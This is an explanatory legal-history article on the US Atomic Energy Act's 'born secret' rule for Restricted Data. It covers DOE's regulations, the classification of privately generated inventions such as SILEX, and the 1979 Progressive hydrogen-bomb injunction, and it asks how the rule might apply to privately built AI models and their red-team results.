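# Born-secret information and the classification of privately generated AI knowledge

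## What does "born secret" mean, and how does it differ from ordinary classification?

In United States law, information is born secret (or "born classified") if it is secret from the moment someone creates it, before any official has reviewed it. Only Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for data on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, has this status. Nearly everything else the government classifies starts out open and becomes secret only when an official decides so under rules the President issues by executive order. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay on the Act and artificial intelligence, describes such ordinary information as "born in the open". The born-secret rule applies no matter who creates the information, so a student working from library books can produce Restricted Data, as can a weapons laboratory.

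The rule dates from 1946 and may now apply to AI. Private companies build most frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies also do much of the red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon. The models' answers, their weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a model) and the test results are therefore often privately generated information, meaning information worked out by people who are not doing government work and have no access to government secrets. Zhang and Henderson think that some models may already have been born secret. Whether they could be right depends first on a definition that Congress wrote for nuclear weapons and reactors.

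### The definition of Restricted Data

The definition is in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section on atomic energy (42 U.S.C. 2014). It covers "all data concerning" any of three subjects: how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to make special nuclear material, and how to get energy from that material. It excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under a separate section. Congress amended the list of definitions twice in 2024 but did not change this one.

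Each subject is wider than it sounds because of how its terms are defined. An atomic weapon is any device that uses energy from nuclear fission or nuclear transformation and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition includes hydrogen bombs but excludes a missile that carries the warhead and is separable from it. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the government adds to the list.

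"Design" is the widest of these terms. It covers blueprints and specifications, the information in them, and research and development data relevant to that information. Research and development includes "theoretical analysis", so a few pages of equations can be weapon design data even if their author never handles any hardware. The energy clause is also broad and, read literally, would cover how a civilian power station uses its fuel. Much of that information is public only because officials have since released it.

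The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of where the information came from. It covers information even if no government employee wrote it, no public money paid for it and no one drew on secret documents. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of security classification, identifies this as one of two features that make the category unique. The other is that information that fits the definition is in the category from its origin, without anyone having to put it there. On Quist's reading, the government's only power is to remove it. He notes that the Act never calls Restricted Data "classified" but implies that it is by providing for its declassification.

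Quist also points out that the two features together can produce an odd result. The Act does not forbid anyone to work out Restricted Data, but a person who does so without a security clearance could, in principle, lose the right to possess their own work.

### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

Nuclear secrecy in the United States began as a private arrangement among scientists. In 1940, as Quist recounts, physicists held back their own papers on uranium fission without being asked by the government, and from June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed such papers before publication. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists had made the same measurement incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it.

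After the war, Congress had to decide what would replace the Army's wartime controls. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and early in 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on August 1, 1946, dropped the distinction and put nearly all atomic-energy information under control.

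The Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 Act, chiefly because President Eisenhower and American industry wanted civilian nuclear power. Congress made only small changes to the definition of Restricted Data, adding "design" and replacing "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". It changed the test for release more. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge, could release data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would pose an "undue risk" to the common defense and security, which lets officials accept some risk in return for some benefit. Quist attributes the release of a great deal of nuclear information to that change and to the 1954 Act's new emphasis on industrial progress and public understanding.

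### How information leaves the category

The statute still refers to the Commission, which no longer exists. The Department of Energy (DOE) now holds its power over Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* section and the one that follows it require DOE to review Restricted Data continuously and release whatever the public can have without undue risk. DOE and the Defense Department decide together whether to release data mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, and the President settles any disagreement.

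Some information leaves Restricted Data without becoming public. DOE and the Defense Department can move data on the military use of weapons into another class, Formerly Restricted Data, which the armed forces handle much like other military secrets. The name misleads many people, because the data is still classified. A similar route exists for information about other countries' nuclear programmes. Since 2013 the agencies have also been able to return such information to Restricted Data.

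Under DOE's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a leak does not automatically declassify the data, although DOE will consider releasing it if the disclosure is credible enough. People with access must not confirm or comment on what they see in print, so an official "no comment" on a published weapon design is not evidence that the design is right or wrong.

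Under the same rules, DOE only presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until its Director of Classification makes an initial determination. The Director must weigh how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group develop a weapon, and how the public would benefit from having it. The Director cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. DOE also presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data, and that mathematics, theoretical physics and most information about civilian reactors are not.

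Quist objected to the 1998 version of the doubt rule because officials cannot "classify" what the statute has already classified. The objection still applies to the current text, and it matters most for private people. Under the regulation, DOE "may classify" privately generated information as Restricted Data, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can do so, in writing and with a notice in the Federal Register. (A Secretary first used this power in 2001, on a laser method for separating isotopes.) It is unclear whether a private discovery is secret before that signature. The statute makes no exception for private data, and a regulation cannot narrow a statute, so the cautious answer is that the discovery is secret from the start and the signature confirms it. But a private author could fairly argue from the regulation's wording that it becomes secret only when the classification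 is signed.

### The offences and the injunction

That a fact is Restricted Data does not make every mention of it a crime. The main offence, in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* section (42 U.S.C. 2274), applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes it to another person, or attempts or conspires to do so. What the speaker had in mind decides both guilt and punishment:

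- If the speaker intends to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation, the penalty is imprisonment for life or any term of years, a fine of up to $100,000, or both.
- If the speaker has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do either of those things, the penalty is up to ten years, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

The second standard is much easier for a prosecutor to meet because it requires no hostile purpose. Under both standards, the foreign nation need not be an enemy, so a literal reading could treat helping a friendly country build a reactor as securing it an advantage.

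Receiving Restricted Data is a separate offence with a stricter test. A person who acquires it, or tries to, is guilty only if they intend to injure the United States or to advantage a foreign nation. Someone who finds a weapon design by accident, or reads one out of curiosity, does not commit this offence. The maximum penalty is again life imprisonment. Zhang and Henderson's summary combines the two offences and wrongly implies that "reason to believe" is enough to convict a recipient too.

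The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* section applies to people who hold or have held certain positions, including employees of the Commission and members of the armed forces. The separate communication offence has no such limit and begins simply with "whoever".

Prosecution comes after a secret is out, but the government can also act earlier. Under 42 U.S.C. 2280 (as of August 2026), the Attorney General may ask a court for an order against anyone who, in the agency's judgment, has violated the Act or "is about to" do so. The court may grant the order once the agency has shown this. Against a writer or publisher, the order would be a prior restraint, which stops publication before it happens, and American courts are ordinarily very reluctant to allow one. The government obtained such an order in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the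 hydrogen bomb. By Quist's count, that was the only time the government had gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply.

### Ordinary classification

DOE's rules use the term National Security Information for everything that an official has classified under an executive order. As of July 2026, the rules named Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, and any order that succeeds it. A President can rewrite this system alone because it rests on an order, while changing the definition of Restricted Data takes an act of Congress.

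Ordinary classification requires two things that the born-secret rule does not. An official with the authority to classify must determine that the information needs protection, and until then it is not classified, however dangerous it may be. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. Under DOE's rules, information with none of these ties to the government can still be Restricted Data.

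Ordinary classification depends on a tie to the government, which limits its reach even in the nuclear field, where the government's claim to secrecy is strongest. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, wanted to protect details of how power companies guarded their plants and fuel shipments against sabotage. The executive order of the time let it classify the government's own safeguards programmes, but these details belonged to private licensees and did not concern a government programme. As Quist explains, the agency therefore had to ask Congress for a new power. Congress granted it in 1980, creating a category of controlled but unclassified information.

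Restricted Data can come from anyone, but it must concern nuclear weapons, special nuclear material or the use of that material for energy. Ordinary classification can cover more subjects, including intelligence, diplomacy, military plans and cryptography, but only if the government has the necessary tie to the information.

Suppose a physicist has no government job, contract or clearance and has never seen a classified document. Working at home, she discovers a new principle for designing a nuclear weapon. Her notes are theoretical analysis bearing on weapon design, so they fall within the statute's first subject, and on the traditional reading they are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. Having the idea is not a crime, but posting it online with reason to believe that someone will use it against the United States may be, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop her before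 she posts it. DOE might eventually decide that the idea is harmless and release it, but she could not make that decision herself.

The next year she finds a fast method for breaking a widely used code. The damage to national security might well be greater, since banks, armies and governments all rely on encryption. But her method has nothing to do with nuclear weapons or nuclear material, so it is not Restricted Data. An official cannot classify it under the executive order either, because the government did not produce or pay for it and does not own or control it. Other laws, such as those on patents and exports, might still restrict what she does with it. If she had done the same work under a contract with the National Security Agency, an official could have classified it the day she handed it in.

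## How has the born-secret rule been applied to knowledge worked out by private people?

The clearest use of the born-secret rule on a private discovery came in 2001, when the Secretary of Energy classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. DOE officials have cited at least two other cases from memory. More often, the government seems to have approached private researchers informally or told them to come forward. Still, anyone who works out something new about nuclear weapons or materials could become subject to the formal classification procedure.

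### Who decides, and by what test

DOE's rules on Restricted Data (10 CFR Part 1045) apply to anyone who generates information "that has the potential to be" Restricted Data, including individuals, companies and universities without security clearances.

DOE issued the first version of these rules on 31 December 1997. According to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an issue of Secrecy News, Steven Aftergood's newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), public interest groups had criticised the very concept of privately generated Restricted Data. DOE kept the power to classify such information but reserved it to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, who must act in writing and cannot delegate it. DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice can omit every detail, and it must protect the private party's interests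 as well as national security.

The section on private information contains no test for the Secretary to apply. DOE wrote the general tests for its Director of Classification, and presumably the Secretary would follow them too. Under these tests, officials can classify information only if they reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. They consider harms such as damage to foreign relations and help to an adversary in countering American weapons, as well as benefits of publication such as economic growth and savings for government programmes.

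The rules also bar officials from classifying information to restrain competition, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to hold back facts that bear only on the environment or public health. The ban on restraining competition could matter to a company whose process competes with a government-funded one, although the company would find the motive hard to prove.

An inventor can roughly predict how DOE will treat an invention from its published presumptions about each field. Uranium enrichment is the civilian subject most likely to cause trouble. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same technology can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. DOE presumes that information about civilian reactors is open, but that presumption does not cover enrichment. It also presumes that details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data, while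 general descriptions of a process and its theory of operation are not. An inventor could therefore probably describe a new enrichment method in outline, but not explain how to make it work.

### What the originator must do and may do

Anyone who generates or possesses material that "potentially contains" Restricted Data, and who intends to release it, must first have DOE review it. Until then, they must protect it at the highest level of secrecy it might need. Few outsiders are likely to know about this duty, and it is hard for them to judge when it applies. DOE's classification guides, which set out topic by topic what is secret, go only to people with a need to know, so a private author has only the published presumptions to go by.

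Part 1045 gives the government little means of enforcing this duty. If a violation does not cause someone to misclassify information, the rules provide only for "administrative sanctions", such as reprimand, suspension and termination. These have no effect on a person who does not work for the government or its contractors. The serious threat is prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act for the separate offence of communicating Restricted Data. An author who skipped the review and published something harmless would probably face no consequences.

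If DOE decides against an author, the regulation gives fewer remedies to someone without access to Restricted Data than to someone with it. A person with access can formally challenge a classification. DOE must give a first answer within 60 days, and the challenger can appeal twice inside DOE. A person without access can submit a written proposal to declassify the information, but the rules set no deadline for DOE's answer. The section on private information does not provide for a hearing before the Secretary signs the decision. The interagency panel that hears appeals over ordinary classification has no authority over Restricted Data.

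An author who obtained a security clearance might count as a person with access and so gain the right to challenge. But the author would then have to submit later work for review if it might contain Restricted Data, and could no longer comment freely on what others published in the field.

### The text before and after 2018

DOE rewrote Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations in December 2018. It received only one relevant public comment, about deadlines for freedom-of-information appeals. In its notes on the revision, DOE explained the change to the section on private information in one line, saying it had reworded the content "for clarity".

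The rewording still bears on the unsettled question of when a private discovery becomes secret. The earlier section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Privately generated restricted data*, said that DOE "may classify RD [Restricted Data] which is privately generated". Under that wording, the discovery is already RD before DOE acts. The current section lets DOE classify privately generated information "as RD", and only this wording suggests that the information becomes RD through the signature. This is weak support for a private author, because DOE presented the change as mere rewording and Congress had not changed the definition. The same revision added a presumption that new information is secret until the Director decides, which favours the government.

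Outsiders lost more from another change to the rules. The old text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, required officials to be able to justify every determination and to explain any departure from the presumptions. If the justification was secret, they had to be able to prepare a version that anyone could request. DOE also had to write an annual report. The 2018 revision dropped these requirements. DOE reasoned that the Director would justify any exception anyway while weighing the criteria, and that it had received only one request for the annual report since 1997.

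DOE also made smaller changes. It added possible help to terrorists to the list of harms. Agencies must now protect material awaiting a decision as Secret, the middle of the three levels of secrecy, rather than as Confidential, the lowest. Under the old text, officials could classify information only if they could identify and describe the undue risk. Under the new text, they need only reasonably expect that risk, although they must still be able to "identify or describe" the harm when they assign a level.

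In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed that Part 1045 expire five years after the new rule takes effect unless the Secretary extends it. The proposal carries out an order by President Trump that energy regulations have expiry dates. Most of the other regulations in it would expire after one year, but DOE gave Part 1045 longer because it helps protect classified information. DOE had also issued an identical rule that would have taken effect in July without a further decision, but withdrew it on July 9 after critics objected. The proposal itself was still pending, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

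The born-secret rule comes from the statute, so it would remain in force if Part 1045 expired. But DOE would no longer be bound by limits it has placed on itself, including the Secretary's signature, the public notice and the presumption that basic science is open. A private researcher would probably be worse off without the regulation.

### Gas centrifuges and the 1972 notice

Much of the government's concern with private nuclear work is about isotope separation. When DOE revised its rules in 2018, it described the private bodies with access to Restricted Data as a very small group, including companies with permits to see the data and companies whose operations involve separating isotopes.

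The gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, was an early example of the limits of American secrecy law. Congress could declare all data on producing enriched uranium secret, but German engineers did not have to obey. Records published by the National Security Archive (2015), a research institute at George Washington University, show that in 1954 Washington prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil. By 1960 American experts were studying the latest West German machine. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, at first doubted whether the centrifuge should be classified, but became a strong supporter of the diplomatic effort to keep the technology from spreading.

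In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice to "any person" working on isotope separation in the United States. Secrecy News later reported that the notice told them to inform the Commission whenever they had demonstrated a separation process, so that it could give them "appropriate classification and reporting guidance".

The Commission asked researchers to report only once a process had worked, although the statute, read literally, would make even their first calculations Restricted Data. It probably did so because it could not review every notebook, and because a working process is far more useful to another country than an untested idea.

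### KMS Fusion

In the early 1970s a private company, KMS Fusion, was developing laser fusion, in which lasers compress small pellets of fuel until they fuse and release energy. Bryan Siebert, a former director of DOE's Office of Classification, told Secrecy News that, as he remembered it, the government considered some of the company's technology classified.

The statute's energy clause covers only the use of special nuclear material, which does not include fusion fuel, so the company's data on fusion energy could be Restricted Data only because of what it revealed about weapons. Hydrogen bombs also release energy by fusion, and DOE's current presumptions still reflect this overlap. DOE presumes that fusion energy work using magnets to confine the fuel is open, but laser fusion is not on the list of subjects presumed open. DOE also presumes that data on how materials behave in the conditions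 of a nuclear explosion is Restricted Data if it is useful mainly for designing weapons.

KMS Fusion's work was also less private than it looked, because it built on the ideas of Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist who had worked for the Defense Department and at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Scienceline, reporting on research by the historian Alex Wellerstein, described Brueckner as a pioneer of laser fusion in the 1960s. In 1968, when he was a professor in San Diego, the Atomic Energy Commission asked him to attend a fusion conference organised by the Soviet Union, and he came back excited about the field. The Commission could argue that Brueckner was drawing on secrets he had learned in government service, an argument it could not make about a physicist who had never held a clearance.

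Siebert's recollection that officials considered the technology classified leaves it unclear what legal step the Commission took. Officials may have issued a formal order or only warned the company. DOE's rule on signatures and public notice came about 25 years later, so officials at the time could treat a company's work as secret without leaving any public trace. Siebert also called the Wikipedia account of the case "inaccurate in many ways", so the more dramatic details online deserve some caution.

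### SILEX

The 2001 case is much better documented. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing a process called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX) since 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. SILEX was expected to enrich uranium more cheaply than the existing methods, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge. Officials told Secrecy News that the government had an interest in protecting the details because the process could help make weapon material as well as reactor fuel.

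In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. It was the first notice of its kind under the 1997 rules. In a few sentences, it names the two companies and states that the process enriches uranium, but it does not identify which elements became secret or why. The decision is unlikely to have surprised the companies, since the rules before 2018 gave "key features of uranium enrichment technologies" as an example of information that should be Secret.

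On the traditional reading, the sensitive parts of SILEX had been Restricted Data for up to nine years by then, and people in Australia had held them for much of that time. The Secretary acted despite the process's foreign origin, but the decision could directly bind only USEC and others subject to American law. Protecting the process in Australia depended on cooperation between the two governments, and President Clinton had written to Congress about SILEX and that cooperation in 1999.

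A DOE official called the process behind the decision "non-adversarial" and told Secrecy News that the owners would not contest it. The owners had reasons to cooperate, because secrecy could keep the details from competitors as well as foreign governments, and a commercial enrichment plant would need a federal licence anyway. Secrecy News called the decision "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech", but nobody sued, so no court considered the objection.

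The project continued after classification, and FAS reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant using the process in Wilmington, North Carolina. FAS and other arms control advocates had opposed the license, arguing that SILEX posed distinctive risks of spreading nuclear weapons. The government kept the technical details secret but let a company use them commercially, which did not address the advocates' concern about the technology itself.

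### Formal decisions and informal pressure

Secrecy News corrected its description of SILEX as the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of DOE's Office of Classification, knew of at least one other, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, another way of enriching uranium with lasers. The newsletter gave no date, company or outcome for that case. Siebert's account of KMS Fusion brings the number of known cases to three. All three involved lasers, and only the SILEX case has a published decision.

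The count of three is probably too low. Weston-Dawkes was speaking offhand, and he described "a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector to tell them their work needed review. The Secretary would not have had to sign anything if a company agreed to a review, or accepted a contract or clearances that bound its staff to secrecy.

A count of formal decisions also leaves out people who rediscover something the government already knows. Secrecy News distinguished new inventions such as SILEX from the many disputes in which DOE objected to an author's manuscript, including the one over Howard Morland's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb. It noted that in those disputes the government had already generated and classified the information.

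The procedure a private person gets could depend on whether the government already has the same information. Part 1045 defines information as facts or knowledge, separate from the document that contains them. Suppose a student works out from library books a principle of weapon design that has been in a government file since the 1950s. DOE could argue that the fact is already classified and that the student's paper merely contains it, so DOE needs neither a decision by the Secretary nor a notice in the Federal Register. If the student had found a principle that no government scientist knew, the rules would require a decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. The student could not tell which situation applied, because the file is secret.

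Congress took up the general problem well before DOE wrote its rules. In December 1980 a House committee published *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a report that covered Restricted Data, secret patents and private research on codes.

The government and the private owner both have reasons to avoid a formal decision. A notice in the Federal Register alerts foreign governments to an important process and gives the owner a decision to challenge in court, where the government might lose. A company that depends on federal licences or contracts has little to gain from a dispute. These incentives weaken when the private party wants nothing from the government. A writer who only wants to publish needs no licence, and if persuasion fails, the government must go to court to stop publication or prosecute afterwards.

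## What did the Progressive case decide about publishing born-secret information?

In March 1979 a federal trial judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, not to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. He decided that the Atomic Energy Act probably barred a private writer from publishing Restricted Data, even if the writer had never seen a government secret, and that the First Amendment did not prevent such an order. The government dropped the case six months later, after newspapers had printed similar material. No appeals court ruled on the judge's reasoning, so the decision binds no other court.

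### How Howard Morland assembled the article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. He had taken two university courses in physics, two in chemistry and one in quantum mechanics. Morland (2005) told a law school symposium on the case that he was lecturing to opponents of nuclear power in 1978 and wanted a model of a warhead to show them.

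Morland began with two encyclopedias that had different drawings of a hydrogen bomb. He interviewed five prominent experts, none of whom, he said, "was both helpful and knew the secret". One of them, George Rathjens of MIT, had for years challenged his political science graduate students to work out the secret, and none had. *The Progressive* then gave Morland $500 to visit the factories that made the bomb's components. He saw six of the seven on unclassified guided tours.

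In November 1978 Morland showed one of the encyclopedia drawings to a veteran of the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos. The veteran remarked on something missing from it, and Morland realised how to combine the two drawings. By December he had a version he thought was fit to publish.

Morland drew on interviews as well as published sources. Knoll, Morland and colleagues (1981), in the magazine's reprint of its articles on the case, list recruitment brochures, environmental impact statements, books and interviews among his sources. They also say that people who knew the weapons programme but could not discuss it openly confirmed the article. An early hint came from a student who had heard it from workers at a weapons plant. The Christian Science Monitor, reviewing Morland's later book, credited "cagey interviewing of unsuspecting scientists" as well as public sources.

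The case was a poor test of how far the born-secret rule extends, because insiders had helped Morland and the government already knew the secret.

Morland and his editors argued that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. As an example, the article described a list of questions about an expected plutonium shortage that Representative Ronald Dellums sent the Energy Department in October 1978. The department replied that it could not answer most of the questions openly, and that the list itself contained secret Restricted Data. Morland also wanted to provoke a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. His editors promised to fight any censorship up to the Supreme Court, and to defy the Court if they lost.

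### How the dispute reached the court

The government learned of the article from people Morland's editors had asked to check it. One editor sent the drawings to Rathjens, who passed them to Washington. The magazine then sent the full article to DOE and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. The findings in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) give the sequence:

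- On February 27, DOE received the article. Its officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data.
- On March 1, DOE's general counsel telephoned the editors, told them that publication would injure the United States and help other nations, and asked them not to publish.
- On March 2, an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret portions so that the article could appear.
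- On March 7, the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court promptly stopped it. The government sued the next day.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and, on March 26, a preliminary injunction that was to last until the end of the case.

The government's lawyers conceded that some of the information was already public but argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore that the article described the essential design of hydrogen bombs. He did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew it. The defendants replied that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it.

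Morland and the editors chose not to seek security clearances, so they could not read the secret filings in their case or discuss them with their lawyers. Morland did not learn which three concepts the government considered central to the secret until September, after the case was over.

### Judge Warren's reasoning

To grant a preliminary injunction, Warren had to find that the government was reasonably likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. He also had to weigh the public interest and the harm to each side.

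The Atomic Energy Act's injunction clause covers only violations of the Act, so Warren first had to decide whether publication would violate it. He read the words "communicates, transmits, or discloses" in the communication offence to include publishing in a magazine. He also found that the statute, as applied to this case, was not vague or overbroad. He did not explain either conclusion in detail.

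The judge spent more effort on whether the information was already public. He identified concepts in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in the open literature. He also gave weight to the skill needed to assemble scattered facts. On this view, a conclusion can be secret even if every fact behind it is public. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

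Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because a country would also need large factories and many skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year.

Warren's treatment of "reason to believe", the lower of the offence's two standards of guilt, is the part of the decision most likely to worry other authors. Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, both maintained that publication would benefit the country, but Warren found that they had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson observe that he seems to have treated that element as proven once the government showed that the data could do harm. He could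 have relied on the warnings that DOE officials gave the editors on March 1 and 2, which gave them grounds to expect harm whatever they believed. An author who consulted nobody would not have had such a warning.

On the constitutional question, Warren relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court condemned prior restraint but said that a government at war might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. He argued that nuclear war could begin without warning, so technical information on the hydrogen bomb was comparable to troop movements in wartime. The comparison is strained, because an enemy can use a sailing date within days, whereas the article could at most have shortened a weapons programme that takes years.

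The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren saw three differences:

- The Pentagon Papers concerned events that were three to twenty years old.
- The government had offered no convincing reason in 1971 why publication would damage national security, apart from embarrassment.
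- In 1979 the government relied on a specific statute. Warren called this the most vital difference.

Warren also claimed that the case met a test two justices had used in 1971. In Justice Stewart's words, disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. But Warren mostly found that the article *could* speed up another country's work, and he wrote of the "likelihood" of injury, a lower standard than certainty. He did make one finding that publication "will result" in such damage, by helping some nations build hydrogen bombs sooner.

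The deciding factor for the judge seems to have been what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate weapons policy.

It is reasonable to be more cautious about irreversible errors, but Warren never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of war. Without some estimate, the same argument would justify suppressing anything that might raise that chance even slightly.

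Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle, warning that similar disputes could arise in other fields, such as recombinant DNA, so he offered them a panel of five mediators with security clearances. The magazine refused, and Warren issued the injunction the same day. Knoll later wrote that the Founders "had not written a 'mediation' process into the Bill of Rights".

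### Why the government dropped the case

In May a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake, as they had another report that both sides agreed revealed all three key concepts. The reports had been open to the public for several years, so the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction.

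Warren refused in June, in a second opinion also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He followed an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure, and decided a mistaken declassification did not count. He admitted he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation.

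This reasoning left the defendants very little they could use to show that the secret was already public. Neither a government document released in error nor a journalist's guess counted. The discovery also undermined Warren's finding in March that the public had no correct description of the American design.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, scheduled a hearing for September 10, and the defendants asked the Supreme Court to order an earlier one. In *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), the Court refused on July 2 because the defendants had waited too long to ask, noting that they had taken nearly three months to write their own brief. The justices did not consider whether the injunction was lawful.

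In August Chuck Hansen, an amateur researcher, circulated an open letter to Senator Charles Percy giving his own theory of how the bomb works. Morland thought the letter contained several obvious errors, although Hansen had some of the main ideas right. Newspapers then published the information, and the government gave up, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. Government lawyers declared the case moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. The Seventh Circuit lifted the injunction on September 28, and the article appeared unaltered in the November issue.

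Knoll believed the government withdrew because it expected to lose on appeal. The timing gives his suspicion some support. In June the government had persuaded Warren that rough, speculative accounts did not reveal the secret, and it could have argued the same about Hansen's letter. But an injunction against one magazine serves little purpose once newspapers are printing the same ideas.

The lawsuit also made more information public than the article alone would have. Morland had made technical mistakes, which he corrected partly from court documents that the government had censored and released. The magazine printed his corrections a month after the article.

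### What the case is worth as precedent

The opinion has no binding force because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and the Seventh Circuit vacated this injunction. Warren's ruling was also preliminary. He held no trial and found only that publication would "likely" violate the Act. Since this was a civil suit, no jury decided whether Morland or his editors had committed a crime.

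The magazine had asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit to hold that the Act's secrecy provisions were unconstitutionally broad and vague. The court's entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, is the single word "DISMISSED", so no appeals court ruled in the case on whether the statute was constitutional.

Warren's opinion offers limited support for the born-secret rule, even as persuasive authority. The government had told him that information could be "classified at birth", but he did not discuss that theory. He accepted DOE's judgment that the article contained Restricted Data and then asked how dangerous it was. He also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without the Act because the threatened injury was so grave. A court could therefore agree with him about this article without accepting that Congress may make all private work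 on nuclear weapons secret from the start.

The opinion is still useful to the government because it is the only ruling on an attempt to stop a private publisher under the Act. Zhang and Henderson use it to predict how courts might treat AI models, though they acknowledge that it is not binding.

### The constitutional dispute

The best argument for the born-secret rule is that the government may need time to judge a discovery before it becomes public. Without the rule, an official could act only after learning of a private discovery, and by then the discoverer might have published it. The government's lawyers told Warren that Congress had adopted the rule for this reason. Quist describes the same rationale, that a new discovery about atomic energy might be so important to national security that it needs immediate control. Warren's argument about irreversible errors strengthens the case,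 because officials can release a secret later but cannot take back a published weapon design. The rule's defenders can add that Congress limited it to one unusually dangerous subject.

The leading argument against it at the time came from James Goodale, a First Amendment lawyer, Yale Law School lecturer and *New York Times* executive. In *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), published three days before the injunction, he argued that every invention combines publicly known facts, so if a new combination is enough to make information secret, the government can claim any idea in the nuclear field, however its author arrived at it. His example was John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who had designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources.

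Goodale also disputed that the Atomic Energy Act applied to publishers. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government had relied on very similar wording in the Espionage Act, and the trial judge had found that Congress did not mean "communicate" to include "publish". Goodale argued that the Atomic Energy Act should be read the same way. Warren's contrary reading is plausible, since a magazine discloses what it prints. But he did not answer the comparison with the Espionage Act, and another court could side with Goodale.

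Goodale and Warren also disagreed about whether publication would make a difference. Goodale reasoned that if an amateur could write the article, people in many countries could do the same. Warren replied that only five countries had hydrogen bombs, some 26 years after the first American test. But he had also found that a country needs a large industrial base to build one, so the small number may have had more to do with factories, money and political choices than with ignorance of the design.

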